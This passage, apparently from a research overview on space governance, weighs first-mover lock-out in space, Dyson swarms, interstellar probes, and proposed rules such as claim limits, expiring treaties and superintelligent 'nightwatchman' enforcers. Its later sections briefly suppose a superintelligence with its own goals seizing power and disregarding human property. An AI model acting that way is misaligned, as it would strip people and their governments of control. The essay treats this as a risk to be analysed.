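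Stone and colleagues assign a probability of about 85 per cent to a large lead in space that a well-resourced follower could still close, about 10 per cent to power in space merely reflecting existing power on Earth, and about 5 per cent to hard lock-out that produces a decisive strategic advantage. These probabilities are their own judgements, not results of their cost estimates. As far as they know, nobody had estimated the cost of this kind of lock-out before, although others had often costed interceptor constellations for missile defence. The 5 per cent excludes other routes that they say could lead from space to a decisive advantage. Still, the outcome they consider most likely is much milder than the permanent dominance that Moorhouse and MacAskill warned of the year before.

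### Would rivals fight back on Earth?

A country that shot down another's rockets would be starting a war, possibly with a nuclear power. The other country could attack the interceptors, as well as the launch sites, factories and cities that the leader still depended on. The podcast with Parrack and Davidson covers jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Stone and colleagues stress that lock-out is decisive only if the leader can maintain it until its industry in space is large enough to outweigh everyone else. Until then, other countries could still use all the ordinary means of coercion against the leader.

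The interceptors could make war more likely before anyone used them. A system that can destroy rockets on ascent may also be able to destroy nuclear missiles. Elsewhere in their paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a state may feel pressure to strike first if it expects its enemy to acquire effective missile defence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it. That would leave space open to rivals, although they might not want to rely on American restraint.

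The US Air Force secretary announced in September 2026 that the country had weapons in orbit, so war in space is no longer a purely theoretical worry. In *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*, Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) expect such a war to be one of attrition, favouring the side whose industry can keep launching replacements. That would help a first mover with factories in orbit, but not one that had spent its money on a thin shell of interceptors. Fighting would also leave debris in the orbits the leader itself uses. Russia's destruction of a single satellite in 2021 scattered more than 1,500 trackable fragments (Salter 2026, *The tragedy of the orbital commons*).

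Peaceful expansion would be harder to respond to. A company that gradually covered the inner solar system with solar panels might never attack anyone or make anyone poorer, so governments would have no clear point at which to go to war over it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think other countries would be more likely to intervene in time if taking space resources for exclusive use clearly violated international law. But a company that only collected sunlight would have a reasonable defence under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty.

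### How easy is it to hold what one has taken?

Attackers seem to have the advantage in space at present, because satellites follow predictable paths and cannot survive much of an impact. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas mention this perceived dominance of offence in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, and complain that military planners speak of first-mover advantages without saying what they mean. A commenter on *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* thinks very large structures would be vulnerable too. A cheap projectile fired from Earth might make a giant space laser collapse, so the commenter expects Earth to win the early conflicts.

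That is a good objection to building one huge mirror, but it is weaker against a Dyson swarm, which consists of separate panels that keep working if an attacker destroys a thousand others. For this reason, Stone thinks a mature swarm favours the defender. But distance gives less protection within the solar system than between stars. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, warns that beam weapons might cross the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles now cross the Earth. Light takes roughly eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, so a defender would have little time to move something as large as a factory.

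The case for permanence is stronger beyond the solar system, if anyone can reach other stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that there are about 10 billion reachable galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. Probes sent to them would need no human passengers, only information and enough machinery to start building on arrival. Accelerating one kilogram to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, so sending a one-kilogram probe to each galaxy would take about 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in about 14 seconds, while humanity would need around ten million years to use it at its present rate.

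This counts only the energy of motion and leaves out braking at the destination. Even a perfect antimatter rocket would need a launch mass of about 14 kilograms for each kilogram it brought to rest. If the launching equipment also wasted 99 per cent of its energy, the total energy needed would still be less than six hours of the Sun's output, which a swarm capturing a thousandth of that output would collect in about eight months. Anyone who controlled even a small part of the Sun's output would therefore have enough energy. It is much less certain that a one-kilogram machine can survive the journey and build a civilisation from rock.

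Over galactic distances, a head start matters less than the speed of the probes. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that nothing can travel faster than light, so rivals might be unable to intercept a first mover's probes. But a rival that launches a year later at 99.9 per cent of light speed would overtake a leader travelling at 99 per cent after about 110 light-years, using about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so the rival would reach nearly all of it first. Because faster probes need more energy, the outcome depends on who controls the Sun's energy. Stone reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that the owner of a partial Dyson swarm could stop others from leaving at all.

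The first arrivals at a star might be able to hold it against later attackers. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that distance makes war require more resources and be less worthwhile, and that a defender could surround its system with dust. At 99 per cent of light speed, a one-milligram grain hits with the energy of about 130 tonnes of TNT. Dust would do much less harm to a fleet that slowed down first, but the fleet would lose much of its surprise and have to fight far from its supplies. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that they know of no standard treatment of the question, and that popular fiction usually assumes attackers win.

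Stone adds that an attacker 100 light-years away sees the target as it was a century ago and must wait another century to learn whether a strike worked. A defender who survived could have rebuilt by then. Stone guesses that in a system that already has a Dyson swarm, a defender could hold out with a fifth, or perhaps a twentieth, of the energy used by an equally large attacker. But Stone expects attackers to have a strong advantage in newly settled systems, because the first arrival would have had only a few years to prepare.

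A rough calculation supports this. Spreading one milligram of dust over every square metre of a sphere the size of the Earth's orbit would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ kilograms, the mass of an asteroid some 65 kilometres across. A one-kilogram probe whose machinery doubled every month would need 58 doublings, or nearly five years, to process that much material. A rival that landed two years after the probe would therefore arrive before the shield was built.

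## Which rules have been proposed, and could they hold?

Rules on distant resources would have to take effect before the first probes leave, because a law is unlikely to remove anyone from a star system they have already fortified. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, suggests several such rules in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He has not vetted them deeply, and expects many of the essay's ideas to turn out misguided or even harmful.

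### Limits on claims, and when they would start

MacAskill would like to delay large-scale extraction and settlement. Governments could ban the ownership or use of certain types or quantities of space resources, or require multilateral approval for each claim. Weaker options include non-binding agreements like the Artemis Accords. A limit could cover objects launched into orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system, or only what lies beyond it.

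Governments might accept a limit more readily if it took effect only when needed. MacAskill suggests rules that start only when an intelligence explosion has begun, or when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. The second trigger would need careful drafting, because ordinary growth in the satellite business could set it off before anyone mined an asteroid. ChinaTalk's *Race for Space Law* values the space economy at $630 billion, rising to $1.8 trillion by 2035. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the space economy is already about half of 1 per cent, mostly from satellites and the services that depend on them.

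Counting only industry that uses materials from space would fix this, but a threshold of 1 per cent might then be reached too late. Growing from 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's economy to 100 per cent takes fewer than seven doublings, so if space industry doubled every month, governments would have less than seven months to respond.

MacAskill also suggests adding a clause on other stars to any new space law. It would either require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system and ownership of anything there, or allow only trips that inspectors had verified as scientific. He thinks campaigners could get this adopted without much pushback, presumably because officials consider very rapid expansion into space highly unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years.

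On this view, small changes of wording could matter because rules written for a few small missions may still apply when missions are enormous. MacAskill's example is the Outer Space Treaty's phrase "the Moon and other celestial bodies", which mentions nearly all the solar system's resources only as an afterthought. The example is weak because the ban on appropriation covers the other bodies just as fully. A better example is the Accords' statement that extraction is not inherently appropriation. It seems harmless when applied to a tonne of ice, but it has no size limit, so a company could cite it while dismantling an asteroid.

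MacAskill therefore wants governments to clarify which private uses would break the treaty. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* he suggests pressing for a shared understanding that "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs a resource keeps it, is clearly illegal. He would also like someone to design a replacement in advance, in case the ban on appropriation collapses anyway once the resources become valuable. That precaution seems wise, because governments that accept a clause thinking they give up nothing by it may stop supporting it when they find that they do give something up.

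### Rules that expire

MacAskill also proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless governments renew them, perhaps every 20 years. His model is Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under interim agreements. Negotiations for definitive agreements started in 1969, and these took effect in 1973. MacAskill credits the temporary terms with helping to persuade other countries to join. The United States had a majority of the votes under the interim agreements but lost it under the definitive ones.

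Latecomers are better protected if permissions to use space resources expire and prohibitions don't. If a mining permit expired, the operator would have to ask again. But if a ban on large claims expired, a leading country could block its renewal and start claiming.

If humanity's energy use doubled every month, Intelsat's nine-year timetable would be far too slow. Energy use would equal the Sun's entire output after about 44 doublings, or less than four years. MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation, rather than after a fixed time. A space agreement could similarly expire after its parties had extracted a set mass of material.

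### A convention at the start of the explosion

In *Idea* (2026), MacAskill proposes settling many of these questions at a single international convention. Technical benchmarks would set a threshold for the start of the intelligence explosion, and a panel of experts would confirm when AI had reached it. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for a month and convene the meeting. Any other country that verifiably paused could send delegates to draft treaties on AI development, the protection of democracy, rights for digital beings, and newly accessible resources on Earth and in space. MacAskill wants the threshold to come late enough for delegates to have capable AI advisers, but before any country has an irreversible lead.

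A month is very little time to negotiate an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union took six months to turn their drafts of the Outer Space Treaty into an agreed text, and they had only one subject to settle and could build on a unanimous declaration. AI advisers could speed up drafting and find loopholes, but governments would still have to decide what to give up. A temporary freeze on large claims seems more realistic than a permanent division of the solar system.

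Delegates in such a hurry would probably borrow from existing texts. For this reason, *Carving up the future* urges people to start drafting principles now. It cites the first Geneva Convention, which grew out of a Swiss businessman's book about the aftermath of a battle. The United Nations' draft on space resources is a closer example, since it repeats the Accords' formula on extraction. Supporters of the permissive reading therefore already have wording for a convention, while those who want limits on very large claims have little beyond the Moon Agreement.

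### Dividing the galaxies

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, leaves the division of distant resources until the end of a long plan. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040.

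*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how this would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of AI chips, inspect each other's data centres, and confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitored. Without that restriction, a country growing by 150 per cent a year would after ten years be nine times as large as an initially equal rival growing by 100 per cent. If the plan worked, nobody would begin the contest for space with an overwhelming lead.

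Superintelligent AI would then help governments decide what to do with the stars. The details are in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because, Alexander writes, the project feared that describing auctions for galaxies in the main text would put off policymakers in Washington. Critics of the plan say people would receive claims on distant resources that they could sell, perhaps after a waiting period. With about 10 billion reachable galaxies, an equal division would give everyone now alive more than one.

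These critics object that tradable claims would make today's inequality permanent, because most people have more use for money than for a galaxy, so the rich could buy up claims cheaply. Similarly, in Russia's voucher privatisation in the 1990s, citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them for little, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

Defenders of tradable claims can reply that the sellers would choose to sell and would still be extremely rich by present standards. This reply is less convincing if people can use extra energy to live longer as digital minds, rather than only for luxuries, because the owner of a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as the owner of one. A ban on sales, like those that protect many pensions, would prevent sales from creating that gap but would also block trades that both sides wanted.

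Another option is to release the resources gradually. The supplement, as its critics describe it, considers distributing a tenth immediately, a tenth after a century and a tenth after a millennium. One critic would begin with everything within 1,000 light-years, which is about one part in 2,500 of our galaxy's disc. That would leave almost everything for later rounds, when people could correct earlier mistakes. But equal shares per head would reward anyone who made millions of copies of themselves, so the rules would have to treat all of a person's copies as one claimant.

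### A nightwatchman on every probe

Any division of the galaxies would need enforcement, but a court on Earth would learn of a theft in the Andromeda galaxy about 2.5 million years after it happened. Delaney and Taylor's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (Forethought, 2026) therefore proposes sending an enforcer with the settlers, developing an idea that the AI 2040 supplement mentions in passing. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects people and property and does little else.

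The nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over the colony the probe founded. It would monitor heavy industry and any new superintelligence, and require every departing probe to carry a copy of the nightwatchman. It would stop settlers from seizing what belonged to others and from burning up resources in a race to claim more. It would also stop them from creating suffering on an astronomical scale or triggering disasters such as false vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The settlers would govern themselves in other matters.

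Delaney and Taylor think this is needed even if star systems are easy to defend, because the defences that keep out a conqueror would also protect a colony that tortured its inhabitants.

The nightwatchmen would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Delaney and Taylor want the expected number of failures, over all colonies and all time, to be well below one. The reachable universe has around 10²¹ stars, so if each had its own nightwatchman and failures were independent, each nightwatchman could have at most a one in 10²¹ chance of ever failing. Identical copies would not fail independently, because one bug would affect them all. Using different designs would reduce that danger, but each new design might have its own flaw.

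Delaney and Taylor acknowledge that their proposal is itself a lock-in. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could halt moral progress everywhere, and someone could corrupt one that was too easy to change. They reply that some lock-in is necessary to avoid catastrophe, and that theirs may be close to the minimum. The nightwatchmen could also end the lock-in by switching themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the settled galaxies too far apart to affect one another, although nothing would then prevent atrocities inside each galaxy.

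They would probably oppose their own scheme without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. This condition is hard to meet, because the guarantees would have to constrain an AI that could overpower an entire civilisation.

The scheme also needs someone to control departures from the solar system. Forethought would exempt slow probes and those that cannot replicate, but a nightwatchman must be in place by the time the first dangerous probe leaves, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up. Anyone able to control departures would already dominate space travel near the Earth, so the nightwatchmen would not settle the earlier contest for the Sun's energy. They would also need a new treaty to protect states' ownership of star systems, because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids such ownership.

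### Would the rules survive, and whom would they bind?

Superintelligence might make any law written today irrelevant. MacAskill's partial answer is that advanced AI could also enforce commitments indefinitely. A rule that was in force when that became possible might last much longer than an ordinary law. Even a rule that lasted only a few years could help if it made an enormous claim to space resources clearly illegal, giving other countries grounds to object early.

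Some critics go further and doubt that property rights will survive at all. They argue that ownership depends on someone with the power to enforce it, and that the Aztecs' ownership of their gold did not stop the better-armed Spaniards from taking it. A superintelligence with its own goals would have no reason to honour a human's deed to a galaxy, and even a benevolent one would have no obvious reason to preserve the existing distribution of wealth.

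Defenders answer that AI might instead be aligned roughly as companies now attempt, so that it follows instructions, obeys the law and defers to certain authorities. Existing governments and owners would then still be in charge, and many would want to keep property. The critics are right that space law offers no protection from an AI that has seized power, but it could still matter if humans remain in control, which is the situation MacAskill's limits on claims are mainly meant for.

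MacAskill estimates that an agreement not to seize space resources could also lower the ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion. But humanity would not reach the lower ceiling until it had used most of the sunlight falling on the Earth, so a pause of a few years before then would sacrifice little growth.

A more serious problem is that limits may restrain only the countries that obey them. MacAskill replies that countries could build trust through repeated cooperation. For example, the United States might pledge to limit how much power generation it adds each year, and China could match the pledge if the United States kept it. Space industry is fairly well suited to this because rockets and vast solar arrays are much easier to see than AI research. But inspectors would have to detect cheating quickly, because a secret project that doubled every month would grow 64-fold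 in six months. The threat of retaliation deters cheating only while the other side is strong enough to carry it out.

MacAskill also argues that a leader should want to share the benefits of superintelligence, because a guaranteed 80 per cent of something very large is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. Both options have the same average value, so the argument will persuade only a leader who dislikes risk or would gain little from the last fifth. That probably describes most governments, but not someone who wants as many galaxies as possible.

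Even a well-monitored agreement may not last. Alexander points to the New START nuclear treaty, which was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. He concludes that an AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. A ban on claims in space would need to last at least until governments had agreed on a replacement.

### An argument from space law, step by step

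The history of space law could be used to argue for acting early, though Forethought's writers have not worked out that argument. The argument would be that rules are easier to agree on before anyone can profit from breaking them. If the rules are vague, the leading power will later interpret them to suit itself, and its interpretation will become established practice. An intelligence explosion would leave little time to correct this, so governments should agree on clear rules now.

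The Outer Space Treaty supports the claim that early agreement is easier, but the Moon Agreement counts against it. Diplomats negotiated both when nobody could make money from the Moon, yet only the Outer Space Treaty attracted the major powers. One likely reason is that it protected either superpower if it lost the race to the Moon, whereas the Moon Agreement put future miners' profits at risk. Uncertainty about who will win may therefore matter more than the absence of profit.

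That uncertainty is shrinking. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* reports that the cost of launching a kilogram fell from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and SpaceX's next rocket may give the United States nearly all the world's launch capacity. The superpowers also gave up territory they could not use, whereas the winner of an intelligence explosion might have to give up a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth.

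The history only partly supports the claim about vague rules. The United States did adopt a reading that suits its companies, but the French delegate had read the treaty that way in 1966, and Luxembourg, which is not a leading space power, later did the same. China also shapes practice. According to ChinaTalk, when the United Nations route fails, the United States turns to legal partnerships and China turns to projects such as its planned lunar research station. The evidence that clear wording helps is stronger, since governments have kept to the explicit ban on claims, although the ban has never required them to give up a large profit.

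It is also too early to say that the permissive reading has become entrenched, because few countries have space mining laws and the United Nations has not agreed on a text. Practice usually has more force once people occupy the ground. *Carving up the future* warns against hasty deals with the example of 1494, when, within 15 months of Columbus's return, Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world by a line through places they had never mapped. Brazilians still speak Portuguese, so the division did have lasting effects. But Portuguese colonists settled far to the west of the line, and in 1750 Spain accepted most of what they had taken. On that precedent, a working mine would do more to entrench the permissive reading than a dozen more signatures on the Accords.

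The faster growth is, the less time there would be for correction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If it took five, each year would bring two decades' worth. The Outer Space Treaty requires one year's notice of withdrawal. In 1967 that would have given other governments time to protest and negotiate, but an industry that doubled every month would grow thousands of times larger before the notice expired. A government could give notice, obey the treaty until the last day while building up its industry, and leave when nobody could stop it from claiming whatever it wanted.

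The number of governments that must agree could also change. Two superpowers settled most of the Outer Space Treaty between them, while the United Nations space committee now needs the consent of 110 members. An intelligence explosion might again leave only two countries that mattered. They could agree quickly, but they might divide space between themselves, as Spain and Portugal tried to divide the Earth. If only one such country remained, it would have little reason to agree to any limits.
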